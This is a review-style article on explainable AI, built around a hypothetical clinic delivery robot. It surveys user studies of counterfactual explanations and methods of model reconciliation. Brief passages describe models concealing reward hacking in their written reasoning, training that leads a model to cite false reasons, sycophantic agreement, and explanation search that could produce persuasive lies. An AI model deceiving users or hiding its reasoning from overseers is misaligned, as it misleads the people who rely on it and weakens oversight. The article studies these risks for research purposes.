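Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. The problem may be worse for models that can control their written reasoning well. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's report and points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any other current model. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

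The simulatability studies offer little reassurance here, because the models they tested had no clear incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has an incentive to conceal something.

The robot's makers could create the same pressure unintentionally. If they retrain the language model on ratings from clinic staff, who give low marks to explanations such as "I wasn't sure about the bridge, so I guessed," the model may guess just as often but cite the rain as its reason. The makers could instead reward explanations whose predictions prove correct when software edits the morning report and runs the model again. Citing the rain would then get no reward on mornings when a dry report leads to the same route.

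## Whether people predict and work better with these explanations

An explanation can be true of the robot and still do nothing for the clinic worker. Suppose the robot tells her, correctly, that in the same rain it would have crossed the bridge with a load of 30 kg or less. Researchers who want to know whether this helped could measure five different outcomes:

- Liking: does she find the explanation clear and satisfying?
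- Trust: does she expect the robot to serve her well?
- Prediction: can she work out which road it will take tomorrow with 25 kg?
- Appropriate reliance: does she follow the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?
- Team performance: do the supplies reach patients sooner?

People's accuracy, trust and confidence often don't rise together. In the StarCraft II experiment, causal explanations improved people's predictions but didn't significantly raise their trust. The volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident but barely more accurate.

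Most methods for producing counterfactual explanations come with no evidence on any of the five. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on these explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

### How people think with counterfactuals

The psychologist Ruth Byrne, who has studied counterfactual thinking for decades, warns in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that some counterfactuals help people understand much more than others. Designers often assume that counterfactual explanations suit people because people already think in counterfactuals, but Byrne recommends looking at the counterfactuals that people create for themselves.

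People tend to create counterfactuals after something has gone wrong, and often use them to plan. A student who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" is close to deciding to study more. People also mention different things in counterfactuals than in causal explanations. When asked what caused a car crash, they tend to name a strong cause such as a drunk driver, but when they imagine how the crash could have been avoided, they tend to change a background condition such as the victim's route home.

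Listeners seem to process causal and counterfactual explanations differently, even when the content is the same. "The robot took the long road because it was raining" brings to mind one possibility, with rain and the long road. "If it had been dry, the robot would have crossed" brings to mind two, the imagined dry crossing and the actual wet detour. In eye-tracking experiments, people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the picture of what actually happened.

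In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) point out that the second possibility gives listeners more information but takes more mental effort. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether counterfactual explanations will help more than causal ones in practice.

### "Because" and "if only"

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations with 127 people. Participants used a simulated app that classified people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five facts such as body weight and units drunk. They first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the actual decision after each. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John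 was over the limit because he drank 5 units." A third saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases without feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations, but the difference was about two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either group. Counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than causal ones on satisfaction and trust, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

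The groups received different information as well as different wording. "3 units instead of 5" gives people a value on the other side of the limit, while "because he drank 5 units" repeats a number already on the screen. The small advantage in prediction could come from that extra number.

In every group, people improved with practice on the yes-or-no facts (the person's sex and whether they had eaten) but not on weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. The clinic worker might likewise learn how rain affects the robot's route sooner than she learns how the load affects it.

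Celar and Byrne removed the numbers from both kinds of explanation, so their counterfactuals had the form "if she had drunk more units" and their causal statements "because she drank few units". In their first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new decisions. Some used the alcohol app, and others used the same app presented as a chemical safety tool, with technical terms that few people know. In both versions, people rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but predicted equally well with either kind. Accuracy depended more on familiarity, averaging 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

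In the second experiment, another 173 people decided whether they themselves would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual group's choices matched the app's correct verdicts more often. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful for planning one's own actions than for predicting someone else's.

However, counterfactual explanations gave better results on only 8 of the 16 cases, and causal ones on 6. In the safe cases, people chose better after counterfactual explanations, such as that a man who had eaten would have been over the limit on an empty stomach. In the unsafe cases, they chose better after causal ones, such as "he was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach". In both kinds of case, the more useful explanation mentioned the bad outcome. If this holds for robots, the clinic worker would learn most on a dry morning from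 "I would have avoided the bridge if it had rained", and on a wet one from "I avoided the bridge because it rained".

Ratings of helpfulness are weak evidence of understanding partly because people are poor judges of what they understand. When Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain step by step how a zipper or a helicopter works, most lowered their ratings of their own understanding afterwards. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation of a machine's decision could create the same illusion of understanding, so that users feel better about the machine without learning why it made the decision.

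### The closest change or a realistic one

Many methods search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, and others require the imagined case to be realistic. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced a game for testing such choices on people. Players keep a pack of aliens and feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good meal makes the pack grow, and a bad one makes it shrink. After every second round, the game shows which meals would have worked better. In the first study, players who saw this feedback did better than those who didn't and rated the game's information as more usable.

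Their next experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), compared two kinds of feedback over 12 rounds. The hidden rule was that more of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the meal also had either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. One group saw the smallest change to their own meal that would have improved the result. The other saw only "plausible" meals, meaning meals that appeared in the model's training data.

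Among the 74 players in the final analysis, those who saw the closest changes had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than those who saw the plausible meals. The researchers had expected the plausible meals to teach people more, since they show what the data really look like. The two groups gave their explanations similar ratings, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference.

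But a player can build a larger pack without understanding the game better. Each round multiplies the pack from the round before, so one good early choice still affects its final size. A player can also do well by copying the suggested meal without knowing why it works. When asked which plants mattered, the group shown the closest changes got 2.9 out of 5 right on average, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. The other group's average of 3.2 was significantly better than guessing, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant.

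Kuhl and colleagues offer several reasons for their result. A small change may feel like a near miss and motivate people to try again, while a large one is harder to take in. Players who have never fed an alien also have little sense of what is realistic. The clinic worker, however, knows what a normal delivery looks like, so an explanation with an odd combination of weather and cargo might confuse her.

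### A range instead of a single value

If the robot says "I would have crossed with 30 kg", the clinic worker may wonder whether it would also have crossed with 25 kg. An interval counterfactual explanation gives a range instead, such as "I would have crossed with any load up to 30 kg."

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI model's help. Each person got either no explanation, scores for how much each feature of the house mattered, a single counterfactual or a range. The experiment had three parts:

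1. People saw the house's details, the model's estimate and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. Those with ranges came significantly closer to it than those with no explanation. The other two groups didn't.
2. People saw only the details, and estimated both the true price and what the model would say. No group did significantly better than another.
3. People chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Those with ranges chose the model significantly more often than those with no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

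Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their comparisons don't establish their conclusion that ranges are superior. In the first part, the estimated benefit was about 0.16 for ranges and 0.12 for single counterfactuals on the same scale, and only the benefit for ranges was significant at the usual threshold.

They also describe the first part as a test of how well people understood the model. But the model's estimate was on the screen, so anyone who moved closer to it would probably have become more accurate without understanding the model at all. The second part tested prediction directly and showed no benefit. The simplest interpretation is that ranges made people more willing to accept the model's numbers.

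### Relying on the machine only when it is right

Being more willing to accept the numbers helped people in that experiment because they tended to make larger errors on their own. With a worse model, it would be harmful. Average results can hide over-reliance, which means following a machine when it is wrong.

Suppose the clinic worker can accept the robot's judgement of whether the bridge is passable or use her own. Her own judgement is right 60% of the time, whether or not the robot is right. The table shows three invented patterns of reliance and how many decisions in 100 would be correct under each.

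| Explanation | Follows the robot when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions if the robot is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% | 74 | 53 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 78 | 51 |
| Exposes errors | 80% | 30% | 82 | 67 |

An experiment with a robot that is right 80% of the time would show that the persuasive explanation improves decisions. If a sensor then failed, the same explanation would leave the user worse off than no explanation, and much worse off than ignoring the robot. To detect this, researchers have to include cases where the machine is wrong and report them separately.

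Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses, sometimes incorrectly. Explanations didn't improve participants' predictions of what the app would recommend, and people tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Participants who saw rule-based explanations nevertheless reported understanding the app better.

Celar and Byrne also reversed every verdict of their two apps, along with the explanations. The alcohol app now displayed, for instance, the explanation that drinking less would put someone over the limit. People who made their own decisions about driving agreed with the app only 43% of the time. Agreement was 53% for the chemicals, where they had no knowledge to fall back on. Counterfactual and causal explanations made no significant difference, but knowing something about alcohol protected people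 from the faulty app.

The same knowledge made them worse at predicting the app. After seeing it get 16 cases wrong, people correctly predicted its next verdicts only 42% of the time, apparently because they still expected sensible answers. The clinic worker could make this mistake too. When she can see that a bridge is dry, she may assume that the robot's flood detector will also report it as dry, even after several false alarms.

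### Building a house with a robot helper

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants, unlike those above, had to act alongside the machine. Each person worked with a simulated robot to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and crafted some items, but only the person could build. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, which are diagrams of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action.

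The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no explanation, though people could always see the game from the robot's viewpoint. The second showed a short status message, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed the robot's decision tree and highlighted the branch in use. This explanation was faithful by design because the tree controlled the robot.

The first experiment measured three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Forty-eight people watched recorded games that stopped every two minutes for questions. Neither explanation improved perception, but both improved understanding of the robot's decisions, the tree more than the status message. Only the tree significantly improved projection, which was tested partly by asking what the robot would do if its inputs were different.

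In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house themselves, as fast as they could. Each worked with the robot three times, once with each display, and believed it was a different robot each time. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how quickly they had built the house alone.

Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with either the tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only the robot's own policy.

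The tree best helped spectators predict the robot, but it didn't help anyone work with the robot faster. Someone who had collected only ratings would still have chosen the tree, because both kinds of participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. They also trusted the robot more when the tree covered only its own policy.

These results come from small groups, and the researchers split experts from novices after seeing two clusters in the building times. Even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience with the game. The finding about experts also depends on the robot, which the researchers had tuned to be highly cooperative. They suggest that experts could already anticipate most of what it did. An expert working with a robot that sometimes behaves strangely might gain more from an explanation.

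#### The cost of attention

Paleja and colleagues attribute the experts' slower times to the attention the display required. A player isn't placing blocks while reading a decision tree. The clinic worker has the same problem when the robot's message arrives while she is preparing a patient.

Together, the two experiments fit the National Academies' distinction between real-time displays and later explanations. The robot could send "Long road, 40 minutes late" during the work and give her the rule behind its choice at a quieter time. Paleja and colleagues didn't test this combination, but it would use each explanation where it did best.

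Some situations leave no time for even a brief explanation. Kong and colleagues distinguish soft protection, in which the machine warns a person and explains the hazard, from hard protection, in which the machine prevents the dangerous action. A person who hasn't been following events may override a correct warning, but an operator who doesn't know the system may also react unexpectedly when it takes control. Explaining beforehand what the machine does in an emergency could reduce the risk of an unexpected reaction.

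### Scoring explanations without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually judge counterfactual explanations by formulas. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested seven common ones:

- Sparsity: how many inputs change.
- Proximity: how large the changes are in total.
- Closeness: how far the imagined case is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.
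- Diversity: how unrelated the changed inputs are to one another.
- Oracle score: how strongly two separately trained models agree on the new decision.
- Trust score: how much nearer the imagined case is to real cases with the new decision than to other cases.
- Completeness: how much of the importance of the model's five most important inputs belongs to the ones that change.

The team collected ratings from 167 people on 85 explanations about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. People judged whether the model's decision seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

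The correlations between metrics and ratings were generally weak and varied between datasets. Combining several metrics didn't reliably predict the ratings any better. A developer who makes an explanation sparser therefore has little reason to expect people to like it more.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, this study was likely to detect a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. Most explanations also received similar average ratings, perhaps because one method had produced them all, so there was little variation for a metric to predict. The five kinds of rating mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that people were reporting one overall impression.

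More importantly, that impression reflects how much people like an explanation. In the alien game, players rated the closest and the plausible changes about equally, but did better with the closest. Proximity could therefore be useful for predicting how well people perform, even if it is a poor predictor of which explanations they like. To find out, researchers would have to compare the metrics with people's predictions and decisions.

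#### Language models as participants

Another way to save time is to replace the human participants with language models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five human experiments to 14 language models that can also read images, and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

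| What the original experiment measured | Average correlation across the models |
| --- | --- |
| How willing people were to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| How well people learned the rules of the alcohol app | 0.71 |
| How well people classified cases with AI advice | 0.67 |
| How much medical staff improved a model | 0.57 |
| How willing people were to act on advice after a refused loan | 0.51 |

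Eight of the 14 models reproduced the order from the alcohol experiment by Warren and colleagues, with counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and no explanation last. That is more than expected by chance, because a random order of three items matches one time in six. But the original experiment found no significant difference between causal explanations and either alternative, so the order the models had to match is uncertain.

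The models also did a different task. Kenny and colleagues replaced the facts about alcohol with nameless variables and new rules, because the models had probably seen the real formula in training. People bring beliefs about drinking to the original task, and Celar and Byrne found that such familiarity has a large effect.

A model that matched people in one experiment could fail to match them in another. Claude Opus 4.8 matched them exactly on the alcohol task, but its results had a correlation of −0.5 with theirs on the task of improving a medical model. In one text-classification task, most answers were so easy for the models that explanations could help only a little.

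Even a perfect rank correlation shows only which explanation is better, but not whether it helps enough to be worth reading. The language models that judged GPT-4's explanations seemed to gain far more from them than human volunteers did. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to narrow down candidate explanations before testing them on people, and say that models shouldn't replace user testing.

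### From the laboratory to the clinic

The clinic worker works with one robot for months, while most of these participants spent between about 15 minutes and half an hour with an app or a game. Over a longer period, a small gain in prediction might grow as she sees more cases. It might also vanish, because she would have learned how the robot behaves even without explanations.

She also has something to lose, which Lee and See's definition of trust requires, but a wrong answer about John's blood alcohol had no consequences for anyone. People with little at stake may accept a machine's advice more readily, or read its explanations less carefully, than they would with a patient waiting.

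Laboratory software can make people pay attention in ways that a robot can't. The alien game hid its "Continue" button for ten seconds so that players would study the feedback, and Celar and Byrne asked for a rating after every explanation. The clinic worker, however, can ignore a message. The explanations in the experiments were also mostly of routine decisions chosen in advance, while she asks about the surprising ones.

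Finally, the machines in these experiments failed in unusually simple ways. The alcohol app was either always right or always wrong, and the Minecraft robot followed the tree on the screen. A delivery robot might be right for weeks, then fail in one kind of weather and give an explanation that sounds as sensible as the earlier ones.

A trial at the clinic could cover these conditions and measure the five outcomes separately. For several weeks, the robot would give explanations on randomly chosen mornings. On a few mornings, engineers would feed it a false flood report while a safety driver watched the bridge. Staff would predict the route before each departure and could overrule the robot. The engineers could then compare predictions, overrides and delivery times on mornings with and without explanations. They could ask staff to rate liking and trust in a separate survey.

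## How the machine can model its human teammate

To choose a useful explanation, the robot's software needs an estimate of what its listener already believes. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, what counts as an explanation depends on what the listener knows, but the definition doesn't specify how a machine could find that out or what it should do if its estimate is wrong.

### Correcting the listener's model

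Suppose the clinic worker orders 15 kg of insulin on a wet morning and expects the robot to cross the bridge. She knows the robot's scoring rule and its limit of 1, including the 0.1 that wind adds and calm weather subtracts. But her picture of the morning contains some errors:

- She doesn't know that rain adds 10 kg to the cargo.
- She doesn't know that the depot packed an extra 10 kg of bandages.
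- She thinks it is windy at the bridge, but it is calm.

She therefore expects a score of 0.02 × 15 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9. The real load is 35 kg and the real score is 0.02 × 35 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the robot takes the long road.

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting the errors in the listener's model that make the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robots that plan. The software holds the robot's own model of the task and an estimate of the listener's. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. The software then looks for the smallest set of corrections, all consistent with the robot's own model, that would make the robot's plan look best to the listener too.

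| What the robot tells her | Score she then expects | Route she then expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.9 | bridge |
| Rain adds 10 kg | 1.1 | long road |
| The depot added 10 kg of bandages | 1.1 | long road |
| It is calm | 0.7 | bridge |
| Rain adds 10 kg, and it is calm | 0.9 | bridge |
| The depot added bandages, and it is calm | 0.9 | bridge |
| Rain adds 10 kg, and the depot added bandages | 1.3 | long road |
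| All of these facts | 1.1 | long road |

A set of corrections E is a complete explanation of the robot's plan π* if

C(π*, M + E) = C*(M + E)

where M is the estimate of the listener's model, C is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. For this robot, the cheapest plan is the route that the score picks. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections. "Rain adds 10 kg to the cargo" is minimally complete here because that one fact is enough.

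The fact about the bandages would also be enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such corrections differently even when they are formally equivalent. The fact about rain seems more useful here because it will help the clinic worker on every wet morning.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. If she hears about the rain and then notices that it is calm, the score she expects falls back to 0.9. A monotonic explanation stays complete whatever else she learns from the robot's model. The shortest monotonic explanation here consists of both facts about weight.

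Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If someone asks why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block, it is enough to say that Fetch can't move otherwise. But if they later learn that the torso has to be low too, they will wonder why Fetch never crouches.

To find a minimal explanation, the software starts from its estimate of the listener's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model. To find the shortest monotonic explanation, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts it could leave out, in any combination, without making another plan look better.

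Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, creating the listener's model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. In block-stacking problems with 10 differences between the models, 2 or 3 corrections were enough. In delivery problems with 5 differences, the listener needed 4 or all 5. The search can be slow because each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets of corrections. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10.

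### How people used the corrections

The same group tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). In a mock rescue, a robot inside a damaged building had a newer map than its commander outside. Twenty-two people first played the robot and justified 12 routes by correcting the commander's map. Most people marked every difference between the maps, but when told to use as little information as possible, they mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

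Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available, with bonuses for good scores. Those who asked for corrections to their map usually judged correctly afterwards. However, whenever they received a complete explanation, the route was in fact the best, so they could have done well by always agreeing with the robot. People also did well on a few maps where the corrections showed only that the route was possible, which suggests they were checking. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict the robot's later routes.

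When the robot's route was the best on the commanders' own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The theory assumes that a person with the right facts can work out the best plan, but people find this hard, and these players lost points for mistakes. The clinic worker might also know every fact and still get the arithmetic wrong.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but this can lead to a higher-cost route. In the rescue task, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections. Routes that matched the commander's expectations required no corrections but had a cost of 16, while compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and required one correction. For the delivery robot, meeting expectations would mean crossing a bridge that the robot's own score rules out.

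### When the estimate of the person is wrong

The 2017 method assumes that the software knows the listener's model. Suppose the clinic worker already knows that rain adds weight and that it is calm, and the bandages are the only thing she doesn't know about. She expects a score of 0.9. If the robot tells her about the rain, she learns nothing and is still puzzled.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, deals with this by marking parts of the estimate as uncertain. If her knowledge of all three facts is uncertain, she could have any of 2³ = 8 models. A conformant explanation works for all eight. Here it gives both facts about weight, because they lead her to expect the long road whatever she thinks about the wind.

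The software can construct two models instead of checking every possible one. In one model the goal is as easy to reach as possible, and in the other it is as hard as possible. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model and is the best plan in the easiest, it is the best plan in every possible model.

Conformant explanations often include things the listener already knows, which can annoy her. The robot can first ask a question, such as "Did you know that the depot added bandages?" If she did, the robot only has to mention the rain.

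The robot can also update its estimate of the clinic worker's model after each reply. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, assign a probability to each set of beliefs a person might have. Suppose the clinic worker's eight possible models are equally likely, and the robot tells her that rain makes the cargo heavier. If her reply suggests that she is 70% confident of this, the four models in which she believes it share 70% of the probability, or 17.5% each. The other four get 7.5% each. The method also adjusts for how each person's stated confidence relates to probabilities.

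Tang and colleagues analysed the dialogues of 184 people who discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an AI assistant. They report that their method approximated people's views better than earlier methods for such dialogues. But participants picked their counterarguments from a list of three. Free conversation would be much harder to interpret, since the clinic worker, for example, might say "I see" just to end it.

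*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) replaces an explicit model of the listener with a predictor, trained on people's feedback, of how an explanation will affect them. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the questioner more control. If she asks why the robot didn't use the bridge, the planner adds "use the bridge" as a constraint and plans again. The robot can then show her the crossing it rejected, with its 35 kg load and score of 1.1, so she can see which number surprises her.

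### Robots that explain their own beliefs

The robot's estimate of the clinic worker is a belief, and she can correct it if the robot tells her about it, for example by saying "I thought you knew about the bandages." Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, want robots to give explanations such as "I believed you were frustrated". Someone who wasn't frustrated would then know that the robot had misread her and wouldn't need to wonder about its goals.

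*What Would I Do If...?*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, describes their main experiment so far, which concerned beliefs about attention. A robot stood in a university entrance hall for 32 hours over four days and tried to start conversations. It used camera images to estimate how far away people were and whether they were looking at it. Its software built a causal model with a part for each person in view, then looked for a variable that, if changed, would have led the robot to approach someone else or act differently.

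The researchers randomly assigned 92 passers-by to see the robot's decision alone, the decision with a reason, or the decision with a reason and a counterfactual. For example, the reason might be that Person A was looking at the robot, and the counterfactual might be that the robot would otherwise have addressed Person B. Each participant then answered one question about what the robot would do in a similar scene. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" 0.

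| Explanation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Decision only | 0.06 |
| Reason | 0.23 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues conclude that reasons helped people predict the robot and that adding counterfactuals removed the benefit, perhaps because the longer explanations overloaded them. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. Each group had about 30 people, and scores varied so much that differences this large could easily occur by chance, although the researchers' regression analysis found them significant.

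The group has since developed a way to build causal models automatically from a behaviour tree, a branching plan that a robot's control program follows. The robot can then explain a decision by referring to its earlier steps. In other work, Love and colleagues found that explanations were more accurate when a language model only put a finished explanation into words than when it generated the whole explanation. They list explanations of uncertain beliefs, such as the one about frustration, as future work.

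A robot also has to decide when to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a very simple model of what people expect. The robot records which actions have followed one another and explains an action only when it breaks the pattern. It then adds the new sequence to the record, assuming the person will expect it next time.

Another option is to display the robot's beliefs continuously. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes) describes a game in which a person and a simulated drone searched for hidden mines. Arrows recommended where the person should go, and a coloured map on the floor showed where the drone's software estimated mines were likely. With arrows alone, some people trusted the drone too much and others too little. People who had both displays rated the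 guidance as more trustworthy but followed the arrows less often. This is encouraging if they ignored the arrows when the arrows were wrong, but the overall rate doesn't show whether they did.

### Collaborative causal sensemaking

Model reconciliation changes only the person's model. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems build and revise a shared causal model together. In its example, a physics student draws correct diagrams of Newton's third law but explains it wrongly. An AI assistant suggests to her teacher that the problem might be vocabulary, instead of recommending a worksheet. The teacher and the assistant test this together, and both update their picture of the student.

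Jain and Khurana sketch an objective for training such assistants:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

- rₜ is the reward for the task at time t, and γ again discounts later rewards.
- d_W measures how far the person's and the machine's models of the world diverge.
- d_G measures how far their goals diverge.
- λ_W and λ_G set how much each divergence counts.
- E stands for the average over what might happen.

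For the robot, d_W is above zero as long as the clinic worker doesn't know that rain adds weight, and d_G is above zero if the robot minimises travel time but she mainly wants the insulin to stay cold.

Nobody can observe a person's model directly, so Jain and Khurana propose several substitutes:

- Graph distance: if both partners draw causal graphs, count the arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to make the graphs match.
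- Mutual prediction: test whether each partner can predict how the other would respond to a what-if question.
- Stress tests for flattery: check whether the machine keeps a well-supported belief when an expert states a wrong one.
- Team results: measure how much effort people spend checking the machine, and whether the team does better than its best member.

Graph distance can miss important disagreements. Suppose the clinic worker knows about the bandages and the calm weather but thinks rain adds only 1 kg. Her graph has the right arrows, so the distance is zero. But she expects a 26 kg load and a score of 0.92, so she wrongly predicts that the robot will cross. Mutual prediction would reveal her mistake.

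Jain and Khurana propose a research agenda and report no experiments. They suggest starting with small parts of the shared model that matter for the task. Assistants could train in simulated worlds where each partner sees only some of the evidence. They also suggest deliberately disturbing a shared model to see whether trust and performance change. This would test whether shared understanding improves teamwork or merely tends to occur in good teams.

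### Agreement without understanding

Taken literally, the objective rewards agreement regardless of how it comes about. Suppose the robot's software rates the bridge as unsafe and the clinic worker thinks it is safe. The disagreement lowers the score by 2 points. The robot could remove it by explaining the danger, which takes time worth 1.5 points. It could also adopt her belief and cross the bridge, which loses 10 points in one crossing out of ten, or 1 point on average. The objective therefore favors adopting her belief, which loses the fewest points on average.

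Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and Jain and Khurana warn that training AI systems to please users can produce it. They say the machine should keep its own hypotheses instead of copying the person's beliefs, present evidence against her hypotheses, and help her revise them. They also suggest rewarding disagreements that lead to tests neither partner would have run alone. Their formula doesn't yet include a term for this reward, and they acknowledge that training against flattery could make a machine overconfident or manipulative.

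If the robot's map wrongly marks the bridge as closed, model reconciliation would replace the clinic worker's true belief with the robot's false one. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a listener might negotiate a change to the robot's model instead, but their search can change only the listener's model.

A machine that can estimate someone's beliefs can also work out what would persuade her. The 2017 paper points out that the search can produce lies if the corrections no longer have to agree with the robot's model. The lie "The bridge is closed" would convince the clinic worker whichever of the eight models she has, whereas a truthful explanation that always works needs two facts. But the lie might also lead her to send an ambulance the long way round. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* cites studies in which people seemed open to such lies if they were guaranteed to help the team.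 It adds that the machine may be mistaken, and that people might forgive a lie less readily than an honest mistake.

True statements can also produce agreement without understanding. Suppose the clinic worker has all three facts wrong and the robot tells her only that rain adds 10 kg. She then expects a score of 1.1, which is right, but she bases it on a 25 kg load and a wind that isn't blowing. She would predict that the robot will cross once the wind drops, although it is already calm and the robot is on the long road. She would still be satisfied with the explanation, so a stand-in trained to predict which explanations satisfy people could miss her misunderstanding.

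Engineers could reduce the problem by having the search continue until the listener's corrected model also gives the right answers to the what-if questions that matter for her next decisions. If the clinic worker needs to know what the robot will do with this load when the wind changes, the robot would have to tell her both facts about weight. It could then check her understanding by asking her for a prediction.

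Jain and Khurana also propose causal graphs that both partners can inspect and edit, with a record of where each entry came from. If the graph shows that the robot avoided a bridge marked as closed on its map, the clinic worker can contest that entry and add that she drove across last evening. The software shouldn't accept her edit automatically, since the river may have risen overnight, but it could check a river gauge. An open record also makes hidden persuasion harder, because other people can find and challenge false entries.

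As with the agent reports that Roy and colleagues studied, editing the graph corrects the robot only if the robot uses the graph to choose its route.
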